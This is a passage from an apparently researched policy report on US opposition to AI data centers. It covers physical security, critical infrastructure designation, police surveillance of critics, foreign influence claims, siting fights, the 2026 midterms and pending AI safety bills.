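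It makes more sense to limit the damage any one person can do. Companies can require two people for the most sensitive tasks, cancel employees' access the day they leave, and keep backups that the same administrator cannot delete. These rules also prevent honest mistakes. A trustworthy way to raise concerns might also help by giving a worried employee an alternative to sabotage, though nobody has shown that it prevents attacks.

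### Secrecy and the neighbors

Developers often give projects code names and ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, mainly to keep plans from competitors and landowners. Security is another reason for secrecy. But residents need to know how a data center will affect their water, electricity bills and sleep, and secrecy makes them suspect the worst.

Informing residents conflicts less with security than it may seem to, because residents and attackers mostly want different information. Residents want to know how much water the cooling will use in August, how loud the data center will be at night and how often the generators will run. These details don't help anyone get past security. Residents have little use for floor plans, guard schedules or wiring layouts. Keeping a building's purpose secret also does little to protect it once hundreds of people have worked on the construction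 site.

How much to disclose about stored fuel and large batteries is harder to decide, because they can endanger neighbors in a fire. Firefighters need the details, but the public could be told just the type of hazard and the evacuation plan.

The Counter Extremism Project recommends disclosing energy and water demands, consulting residents and giving them a real way to appeal. It also wants data center operators, utilities and local police to share information, because each may know only part of what is going on. No one has tested whether either recommendation reduces attacks on data centers. Dieter Rucht's comparison of movements against nuclear power offers some support for early consultation. Disclosure would be worthwhile anyway, because residents are entitled to know what officials are approving.

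### AI as critical infrastructure

The U.S. government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, whose failure would seriously harm the country. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI in August 2026. The new sector would include the most advanced models and their developers, data centers, AI chips, and the systems that deliver AI to users. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already manages eight other sectors, would be the lead agency.

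Companies in the sector would get federal services, often free, including security software, help responding to attacks and keeping operations going, and up-to-date intelligence about threats. The government would also give the sector higher priority when allocating its limited resources. Most of this is designed to stop hackers rather than arsonists, although warnings about threats could help against both.

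Designation would not by itself require a company to build a fence or keep backups, because most cooperation between CISA and private owners is voluntary. Binding rules come from other laws. Under a 2022 law, for instance, CISA must require certain companies in critical sectors to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. Congress could add duties for AI companies, such as minimum backups, with or without a new sector.

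Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that the most advanced models will probably be covered eventually, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. Other industries, including space and cloud computing, have also asked for their own designation. Hayden also expects agencies to fight over which should lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken on a bigger role in AI.

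Taxpayers, including those who oppose the data centers, pay for the services that companies get for free. The owners would still pay for their own guards and spare equipment. Utilities can usually recover approved security costs through their rates, so unless regulators charge the data center directly, households could pay to protect the substation that supplies it. In towns where the main complaint is already the electricity bill, that would give opponents another reason to object.

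## Policing, surveillance and the extremist label

Securitization means treating a political dispute as a security threat that justifies exceptional powers. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in a 1998 book. It begins when someone in authority declares that an enemy threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation. This is only an attempt at securitization until the public or the legislature accepts it. Officials can then do things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as detaining people without trial.

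To securitize the dispute over AI, officials would have to claim that opposition itself endangers the country and then use unusual powers against opponents. American officials have made that claim repeatedly since 2025, but there is much less evidence that they have used such powers.

### What the threat reports contain

The journalist Daniel Boguslaw obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, and described them in WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* (2026). The United States has about 80 fusion centers, which are offices set up after the September 11 attacks where local, state and federal police share intelligence.

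The phrase "anti-tech violent extremism" in the documents comes from the New York police department's intelligence bureau. Its analysts expected AI to create a "chaotic atmosphere" over the next five years, in which large protests might "devolve into civil unrest". WIRED did not find the phrase in any public DHS or FBI guide to extremism.

The New York analysts also discussed the Zizians, a small group with extreme beliefs about AI. Prosecutors have charged three of its members with murder. The analysts worried that the trial of the alleged leader, Ziz LaSota, would spread "paranoid views regarding AI", and mentioned the belief that people must make a coming godlike AI obey human morality or face the consequences. Many AI safety researchers would describe their work in close to the same terms, though without the word "godlike". The murder charges are a good reason to investigate the Zizians,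 but they are little evidence about other people who share some of the group's fears.

Other reports are too general to be of much use. Analysts in Western Pennsylvania wrote that foreign states, criminal groups and "homegrown violent extremists or environmental extremists" might target data centers, a list that covers almost anyone who might attack any large building. Several fusion centers also tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*.

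*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a December 2025 bulletin that a fusion center inside Philadelphia's police department sent to other fusion centers around the country. The analysts judged that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, but admitted they had no specific information about plans to do so in the area. Their evidence included an unnamed person online who wanted to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme, and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected speech or protest, as an indicator of risk.

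Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, objected to the bulletin associating critics of AI with terrorists. He called their complaints "legitimate, popular political concerns". Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* reports a broader fear among critics that the new category could lead police to monitor peaceful opponents and treat them as criminals.

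Police can legally read public posts, and the analysts may have broken no rule. Federal regulations bar many police intelligence databases from storing a person's political views without reasonable suspicion of a crime, but the bulletin did not name the person it quoted. The post was probably legal too. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has allowed the government to punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to cause imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. The practical danger is that an officer who has read that disruptive protest is a sign of terrorism may treat a loud resident at a zoning hearing as a suspect.

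This has happened in Pennsylvania before. In 2010 Governor Ed Rendell apologized because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for reports on advocacy groups, including opponents of fracking.

### The wider campaign against domestic terrorism

National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Trump issued in September 2025, gives these reports more weight. WIRED describes it as an instruction to target anyone with "anti-American", "anti-Christian" or anti-capitalist beliefs. Gizmodo describes it more narrowly, as a strategy for investigating political violence that focuses on groups with such views. On the narrower reading, prosecutors still need a crime to charge, but people's politics can help determine whom the authorities investigate.

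In December 2025, then-Attorney General Pam Bondi told the FBI to compile a list of groups engaged in domestic terrorism. Her memo counted "targeting of public officials or other political actors" as terrorism, according to Mondaq's *A new year and a renewed focus on foreign influence laws*. The shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis would clearly fit, but "targeting" is vague enough to cover much milder conduct. A memo can affect which cases agents spend their time on, even though it cannot change the federal definition of domestic terrorism.

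The FBI has since built a center to carry out NSPM-7, with staff from the tax service and other agencies, according to Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show*. In an article republished by Techdirt in July 2026, Melinda Haas noted that Congress had never approved the memorandum and called it the "legal engine" of a wave of terrorism prosecutions against left-wing protesters.

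This campaign comes closer to securitization than anything in the fusion center reports, but AI is not its main subject, and NSPM-7 does not mention it. Opponents of data centers could still be targeted, since many of them say the projects enrich billionaires at local residents' expense, which an official could call anti-capitalist.

### The case for watching

The agencies have a reasonable case, because the attacks and threats are real. On April 15, 2026, five days after the firebomb at Sam Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's top executives was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and the police did not arrest him. That month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin the children of its employees. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for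 Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) cites records of several more threats that San Francisco police had responded to.

Police also have a duty to prevent attacks, and if they wait for evidence of a specific plot, their warning may come too late. A lone attacker has no organization for an informer to join, so a public post may be the only sign. Altman's alleged attacker reportedly talked about "Luigi'ing" technology executives months beforehand. The Philadelphia analysts wrote their bulletin four months before the April attacks. They expected attacks on buildings rather than homes, but they were right that some hostility to AI would turn violent. If officers had ignored a threat and somebody had died, the public would have blamed them with good reason.

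The FBI told both WIRED and Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend violence and other federal crimes. Critics object mainly to surveillance of people who have shown no such intention. The agencies' case for that is much weaker, partly because of the numbers involved.

### Ten attackers among 190 million

Quinnipiac found that 73% of American adults, or roughly 190 million people, were concerned about human survival. Suppose ten of them will attack someone or something over AI next year, and the police use a program to screen everyone's posts. The program catches nine of the ten attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which is probably better than any real program would do.

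The number of false alarms is

0.01 × (190,000,000 − 10) ≈ 1,900,000.

The police would have a list of about 1.9 million people, nine of them attackers, so each person on the list would have about a 1 in 211,000 chance of being an attacker. Spending one hour on each name would keep 950 officers busy for a year. For half the people on the list to be attackers, the program could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 21 million.

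An agency could reply that nobody proposes to screen the whole country and that real investigations start with a tip. The same arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose that people report 2,000 acquaintances who have talked about a specific attack, and that five of the ten attackers are among them. A check as accurate as the screening program would find four or five attackers and wrongly flag about 20 other people. Nearly one in five of those flagged would be attackers, and detectives could look into all of them in a week or two.

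The check is no more accurate in the second case, but it is applied to people who have already done something unusual. Opposition to a data center and fear of extinction are both far too common to help identify an attacker. Buying a weapon and asking where an executive lives are much rarer, and the White House investigation began with a mother's tip about weapons.

### Arrests at meetings and protests

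By August 4, 2026, police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centers, according to *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (Morales, 2026). Most had acted peacefully, and most had broken only what Morales calls "petty rules".

That is a small number for a movement with hundreds of local groups, though it is a minimum, since some arrests never reach the news. It is still far more than the seven people prosecutors have charged over the year's most prominent attacks and plots in the United States. Five of those seven were charged in the White House case, where AI was at most a side issue. Protests are much more common than attacks, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds.

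Arresting a resident who will not leave a microphone is not securitization. Police have used the same ordinary laws to remove people from school board meetings for the same reason. Boards could still avoid many of these arrests by giving speakers more time, which would take an hour or two.

### The claim that China drives the opposition

In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on the data center debate. Cotton wrote that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to manipulate public opinion, and pointed to left-wing nonprofits funded by an American businessman in Shanghai. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked for a briefing on the same subject days earlier, according to *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026). Later that month,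 *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) cited one source who said that a grand jury was investigating a China-based funder of left-wing activism. An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law or that the money affected public opinion of data centers.

The most concrete evidence of foreign involvement came in August, when the social network X said it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X said 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy in ways that could manipulate the debate (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). X itself called the debate "legitimate" (TechSpot, 2026, *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears*).

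A Clemson University researcher then checked how many people had responded to the accounts and found that most had no engagement at all (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). X's findings are fair evidence that somebody, probably in China, tried to exploit the dispute, but not that the attempt worked. X also belongs to Elon Musk, who builds AI data centers and has an interest in discrediting their opponents.

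Local concerns such as electricity bills and noise explain the opposition to data centers more simply than a Chinese influence campaign does. About two-thirds of American adults oppose new data centers, and 200 accounts that almost nobody read cannot have persuaded them. China does have an obvious motive to slow American AI, and a campaign could work through channels that X cannot see. But if China were the main cause, opposition should be strongest among people who had seen the propaganda, and nobody has shown that it is.

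Trump went much further than X. On September 14, he posted, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," and warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. In a later post, he mentioned using the criminal and civil justice system against "BAD" actors. In these posts, he treats opposition to AI as a threat to the nation. The public may not accept that claim, since most people would be among the accused.

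**The Justice Department's warning**

On September 16 the Justice Department reminded the public of the penalties for acting as an undisclosed foreign agent. Two laws apply, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026). The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or individual to register and disclose it. Section 951 of the federal criminal code covers agents of foreign governments who fail to notify the attorney general, usually in cases that resemble spying. Violating Section 951 carries up to ten years in prison, according to Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*.

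Klippenstein reads the warning as a threat to critics of AI, which is plausible but unproven. The warning said that people could face liability for furthering a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations, and it came two days after Trump's first post. But the department named no protests, and Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) treats the same text as an attack on protests against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. Another possible reason for the timing is that the department had unsealed charges a day earlier against five people accused of planning attacks for Russian intelligence, according to the Department of Justice's *Members of Russian Intelligence Services Network Charged with Conspiring to Finance Terrorism* (2026).

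Both laws require a person to act as somebody's agent. A resident who opposes a data center does not become China's agent just because China also wants it blocked. But a retired teacher who reads about "criminal liability" may not know this, and a vague warning can discourage people from speaking out even if prosecutors never act on it. *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026) describes the announcement as unusual.

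The administration had earlier made such cases harder to find. In 2025 it closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had supplied many of the department's investigations, and told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling espionage, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). The task force would have been the natural body to look for any large Chinese campaign against data centers.

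### What companies want to share

AI industry groups have spent months lobbying the government to classify AI as critical infrastructure. According to *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026), the change would make it easier for companies and federal police to exchange information about American citizens. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that the classification would mainly be used to surveil individual critics.

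The lobbying is public, but the claim about its motive depends on those sources. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the August proposal for a new sector, argues that other critical industries now depend on AI. It also campaigns for stricter regulation of AI companies, so it is unlikely to be organizing spying on their critics. A rule can still have effects its supporters did not intend. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting any information exchange to threats and hacking, and by barring companies from passing on lists of people who attended a protest.

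Companies can also monitor critics without a new law. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports one such project in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. A company that has received death threats has good reason to look for more, but no comparable reason to keep files on people who dislike its products.

### Earlier laws against militant movements

Governments have sometimes responded to sabotage by militant movements with new terrorism laws. In 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act after years of raids and threats against laboratories and fur farms. The act makes it a federal crime to damage the property of a business that uses animals, or to put people connected with it in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, in order to interfere with the business. Because property damage is enough for a conviction, a person can be guilty under a "terrorism"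 act without having endangered anyone. Sentences depend partly on the cost of the damage. The act exempts peaceful protest.

Prosecutors have used the act only a few times. They charged four Californians over demonstrations at researchers' homes, but in 2010 a judge dismissed the case because the indictment did not say clearly enough what the four had done. They had more success against two men who released about 2,000 mink from an Illinois fur farm in 2013. Ordinary laws already covered most of this conduct, and the FBI's earlier campaign against the Earth Liberation Front relied mainly on arson and conspiracy charges.

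Britain went further in July 2025, when it banned Palestine Action as a terrorist organization. The group had damaged arms factories for years, and in June its members sprayed paint into the engines of two military aircraft. British law counts serious damage to property as terrorism if the purpose is to influence the government for a political cause, even if nobody is in danger. Belonging to a banned group, or inviting support for one, is punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

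The ban on Palestine Action changed whom the police arrested. By the end of 2025 they had detained more than 2,000 people, mostly for holding signs in support of the group. Many were pensioners who had never damaged anything. In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful, though it stayed in force while the government appealed.

The United States has no equivalent procedure for banning a purely domestic group, and the First Amendment would probably protect the people with signs. Lawmakers could more easily follow the American model of longer sentences for damage to a favored industry and pass a special law for data centers. Such a law would add little, since the man accused of attacking Altman's home faces attempted murder charges under existing law. Its main effect might be to label people as terrorists for minor damage, such as breaking a fence.

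### Whether repression feeds violence

Lubrano predicts that treating peaceful critics as extremists would help actual extremists. Anti-technology extremists already believe that a technological elite uses surveillance to control everyone else. If police watch a town hall meeting because residents are complaining about a data center, the extremists can point to it as proof. Lubrano accepts policing and recommends better protection for people and infrastructure. But he thinks European anarchist attacks, which seldom cause casualties, do not justify the American government's decision to make left-wing terrorism a top priority.

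Research on terrorism offers some support for the prediction. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte studied six British measures against violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a clear fall in the risk of new attacks, and overall they found stronger evidence for backlash than for deterrence. Dugan and Erica Chenoweth found that between 1987 and 2004, Palestinian attacks held steady or rose after Israeli repression and generally fell after conciliatory steps. Both studies concern armed conflicts with thousands of deaths, so they are at best a rough guide to a dispute over data centers.

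Arrests and long sentences, however, greatly reduced the Earth Liberation Front's sabotage, and no wave of revenge followed. This may be because the FBI went after the people who had set the fires. In Northern Ireland in 1971, by contrast, the government interned hundreds of people without trial, many of whom had no part in the violence, and the violence got much worse. Repression seems most likely to backfire when it punishes people who have done nothing.

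By that standard, the American response to hostility toward AI is mixed. The prosecutions over the attack on Altman's home and the substation in Arizona concern specific crimes, but the Philadelphia bulletin and Trump's posts are aimed at a much larger group. So far, the bulletin and posts have put opponents under suspicion but not in prison, and there is no sign that they have made anyone violent.

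A more immediate harm is that people may stop talking to the police. In 2025, Stop AI warned the police about one of its former members. Activists who expect the police to list them as extremists have a strong reason not to give such warnings.

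## Effects on data center siting, elections and AI law

Most opponents of data centers in the United States have kept to zoning hearings, lawsuits and votes, which have stopped or delayed projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Attacks and threats have frightened officials and executives, but there is little sign that they have stopped any data centers.

### How a project gets stopped

A developer often needs the local government to rezone the land. A planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and then an elected council or county board decides. This gives residents an early and easy way to object. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* describes a $1.5 billion proposal in Peculiar, Missouri. Residents opposed the project because of its appearance, noise and effect on house prices. In October 2024 the city moved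 to strike data centers from its zoning ordinance, which effectively ended the project.

If the land is already zoned for industry, the developer may be able to build without a vote. Opponents then look for other approvals to contest, such as those for power lines or water use. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the state's approval of wells for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI, arguing that the state had ignored its own public notice rules (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*).

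Lawsuits tend to challenge how officials made a decision, because courts are reluctant to second-guess whether a data center was a good idea. Developers can also sue a town that refuses a project, which may then have to defend its decision against a much richer company. Saline Township in Michigan settled such a lawsuit after its board had voted against a project.

A moratorium freezes new approvals for a set time, usually so officials can write rules. It does not reject any particular project, but a developer paying to keep an option on the land may not be able to wait.

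Voters can also remove officials who support data centers. In June 2023, residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it the next month. A new council cannot always undo what the old one approved, however. In Festus, Missouri, voters replaced every incumbent up for reelection, but the council had already approved a $6 billion project.

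### What the counts include

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. It calls a project "blocked" if local officials deny it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and "delayed" if the schedule slips while the developer keeps seeking approval. Its staff compile the figures from local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Data Center Watch has described itself as a consulting firm that helps clients judge political risks to their projects, so it has some commercial interest in the risks looking serious.

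Two other trackers, Heatmap Pro and Relae, count only cancellations. Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media (Heatmap, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Relae is a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026).

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Value | What it counts |
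|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Late March to June 2025 | Not given | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | "Dozens" | $152 billion or $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September 2026 | Not given | About $130 billion | Canceled |
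| Relae | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled |

A few very large projects dominate these totals. One $24.7 billion plan in Virginia made up more than a third of the first $64 billion that Data Center Watch reported. The $98 billion from spring 2025 was well over half of that year's total, which Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives as $152 billion in one place and $156 billion in another. A change from one quarter to the next may therefore depend on two or three projects and be a poor measure of how strong the opposition is.

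Heatmap's figure for the summer of 2026 is twice Relae's. Heatmap considers its figure an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their expected cost. Data Center Watch's numbers include both canceled and delayed projects, so the $98 billion does not represent cancellations alone.

None of the trackers can show what would have happened without the opposition. Developers propose more data centers than they build. A developer who cannot find a tenant or enough electricity may withdraw after an angry hearing and leave the impression that local opposition stopped the project. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming local opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

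### The Digital Gateway in Virginia

The $24.7 billion plan was the Prince William Digital Gateway, which would have covered about 2,100 acres next to Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. Landowners proposed it in 2021, and the developers QTS and Compass planned to build it. Opponents objected to the noise, the strain on the power grid and the damage to historic land.

In June 2023 the chair of the county board, who supported the project, lost a primary to one of its critics. The outgoing board approved the rezoning that December, after a hearing that lasted more than 24 hours. Opponents filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. In August 2025 another judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given the public proper notice of the hearing.

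QTS abandoned the project in early July 2026, and the research company S&P Global attributes the collapse to local protests and legal challenges. The opponents had lost the decisive vote in 2023, but they won on a point of procedure and by delaying the work for two and a half years after the approval. A developer's costs, power supply and alternatives can change in that time, so the lawsuits may not have been QTS's only reason.

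### Moratoriums and the November ballot

State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine initially came closest to enacting one. Its legislature passed a bill that would have halted new data centers needing 20 megawatts or more until 2027 and set up a council to study their effect on the grid and electricity prices. The governor vetoed it but was willing to sign a slightly different version, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*. Data Center Watch says the state was one House vote away from a ban.

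On July 14 New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year. By then, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or delays. Six of those bills had failed, and Maine's governor had vetoed the one in her state. Most proposed statewide moratoriums have therefore not taken effect so far, though the prospect of one can be enough to make a developer look for a site elsewhere.

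Local votes have gone much worse for the industry. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and approved all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters sided against data centers. The activist group Humans First counted 46 wins out of 47.

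Part of that disagreement may come from differences in what counts as a data center measure. The 41 include outright bans, a 180-day pause in Maine, and a vote in Emporia, Kansas, on a type of battery storage. The towns were also not a random sample, because people start measures where they expect to win. The result does not mean that 40 out of 41 American towns would vote the same way, although national polls also show a clear majority against building data centers nearby.

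### What developers changed

Developers have moved deeper into rural areas, where Levy found that they faced an unusual alliance of conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmentalists. Some have also redesigned their projects. After objections in Henrico County, Virginia, DC Blox withdrew a plan for up to 195,000 square feet and proposed a single-story building a third of that size, behind a self-storage business. That part of the property needs no rezoning, so the company also avoided another rezoning vote.

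In January 2026 Microsoft pledged to pay electricity rates high enough to cover what its data centers cost the grid, to stop asking for local property tax breaks, and to replenish more water than it uses. In March several of the largest technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. Residents cannot enforce these pledges, but a Florida law requires large data centers to pay the full cost of their power.

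Secrecy around data center projects seems to have changed least. Voters in Festus threw out incumbents over a data center whose operator nobody had publicly identified, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Relae lists a lack of transparency among the main themes of the cancellations it tracks.

**Grid limits and financing**

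Local opposition is only one of the reasons that data center projects run late. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate looked at 140 projects due to open that year and estimated that 30 to 50% would be delayed, according to Hiar (2026) in *Data center construction delays grow*. It blamed local opposition and shortages of power and grid equipment, but the estimate does not show how much of the delay each caused. Sightline knew of only nine canceled projects at the time, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported. Money is another constraint. In June a witness told the Senate Banking Committee that AI investment had become "increasingly risky and capital intensive", the Miami Herald reports.

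Design changes are also ambiguous evidence of the opposition's effect. A developer may go to the countryside because neighbors objected in the suburbs, or because only the countryside has a thousand acres for sale. A private power plant can reassure residents about their electricity bills, but it also gets a data center running before the utility can connect it, and it may attract new opponents who don't want to live near a gas turbine. A change that costs the developer money and doesn't speed up the project, such as giving up a tax break or shrinking the building, is better evidence that the opposition had an effect.

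Construction has meanwhile kept growing. The real estate firm CBRE found a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in North America's main markets in the first half of 2026, up about 25% in a year, according to Data Center Frontier's *Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*. Customers had already leased 80% of it. These projects were approved before the recent surge in cancellations, so a slowdown caused by the opposition might not appear in these figures for another year or two.

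### Whether violence added anything

Opponents of data centers were already winning before the attacks of April 2026. The number of active opposition groups had grown from 396 to 833 in the first three months of the year, Fortune (2026) reported, and Data Center Watch counted 75 disrupted projects in that time. In the next quarter, when someone shot at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis and someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's, the number of disrupted projects fell to 45, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The attacks probably did not cause the fall, since projects take months to fail and the quarterly totals vary widely anyway. But the success of lawful opposition before the attacks is evidence against the claim that violence was needed.

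The way projects end is also evidence against violence as the main cause of cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that of the 16 cancellations Relae recorded in the summer of 2026, seven were formal denials, four followed zoning bans and five were withdrawals by the developer. Fear could have influenced some of these decisions, since a councilor who votes no after reading about Gibson is unlikely to admit being afraid. But in Saline Township, where threats drove the treasurer to resign, construction went ahead. A radical flank effect, in which violence makes peaceful opponents seem more reasonable, is also possible, but the peaceful opponents' gains began too early for it to explain much.

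People on several sides used the attacks to support their arguments. Altman called for calmer "rhetoric and tactics", a request that covered both lawful criticism and firebombs, while critics of the AI safety movement blamed the movement's warnings for the attacks. DeepLearning.AI's article covered the Maine bill, the Festus election and both attacks under a subtitle about "political action and violence". It distinguished lawful acts from violent ones, but it counted the attack on Altman's home as an example of antipathy toward data centers, although the writings attributed to the accused are about extinction. Mistakes like this make the opposition to data centers look more violent than it is.

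In posts in September, President Trump accused opponents of conspiracy and treason, charges that could apply to peaceful residents as well as arsonists. None of this did obvious political damage to the opposition. Seven months after the attacks, candidates across the country campaigned against data centers and won.

### The midterms and AI safety law

Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa ran on a complete pause, which by one estimate could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centers.

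It is less clear whether data centers decided these races. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) argues that the issue probably flipped few votes, even though candidates or their allies in 136 federal and governors' races ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by four survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, suggests instead that Republicans suffered from their ties to an unpopular industry.

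Neither side has strong evidence about whether data centers changed who won, though their effect on what the winners promised is more certain. In exit polls, more than half of voters named data centers among their most important issues, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), but someone can care about an issue and still vote for their usual party. Humans First found that Republican counties with data center projects swung away from the party, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Republicans lost ground in much of the country, so the finding matters only if those counties swung further than similar counties without a project.

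Most of those promises concern land, electricity and taxes. James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, an exemption that one research group expects to cost $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). AI safety laws instead deal with what the most advanced models can do and who checks them before release.

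In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate AI, which the newsletter Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
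- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The timing, content and supporters of these bills give little sign that anger over data centers is driving them. The timing is weak evidence, because lawmakers proposed all three before the winners of the midterms had taken their seats. The content would not help a resident worried about water or an electricity bill, since a rule about testing models affects neither. The supporters are the strongest evidence. In the survey researchers' own poll, 52% of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities, yet the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, so voters can evidently oppose data centers without their representatives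 wanting to regulate AI software.

Anger over data centers could still help such bills indirectly. An unpopular industry has more trouble blocking laws of any kind, and when the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will control the committees that can question its executives. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey joking that technology chiefs will have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Lawmakers at a hearing about electricity prices can easily ask about safety too.

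The anger could also draw lawmakers' attention away from AI safety. Some of the House Democrats due to take leading positions have urged a national moratorium on new data centers, the Alabama Reflector reported in November. A lawmaker who votes for a moratorium can claim to have stood up to the AI companies without regulating the models they already run. Researchers will best be able to test this in 2027, by comparing how members from districts with data center disputes vote on safety bills with how other members of their party vote.

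### Whether the opposition is overblown

Elias Wachtel of *The Atlantic* has argued that "the data-center panic is overblown" because most complaints exaggerate the drawbacks and ignore the benefits. DeepLearning.AI says that big companies often use far less water and electricity than the public believes, and that newer buildings recycle their cooling water. Data centers can also bring in substantial local tax revenue while adding few children to local schools.

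These are fair corrections to some of the claims made at public meetings, but an average is of little use in judging the effect on a particular town. A data center that uses a trivial share of a country's water may still use a large share of one aquifer during a drought.

Whether the complaint about bills is justified depends on who pays for the equipment. If a utility spends $200 million on lines and a substation for one data center and recovers the money from its 500,000 customers, each pays an average of $400 over the years. If the data center pays instead, the complaint no longer applies, unless the data center closes early and leaves the other customers with the remaining debt. A resident quoted by Fortune thought the cost of such improvements "doesn't go to the developer", which is largely right where regulators spread it over all customers.

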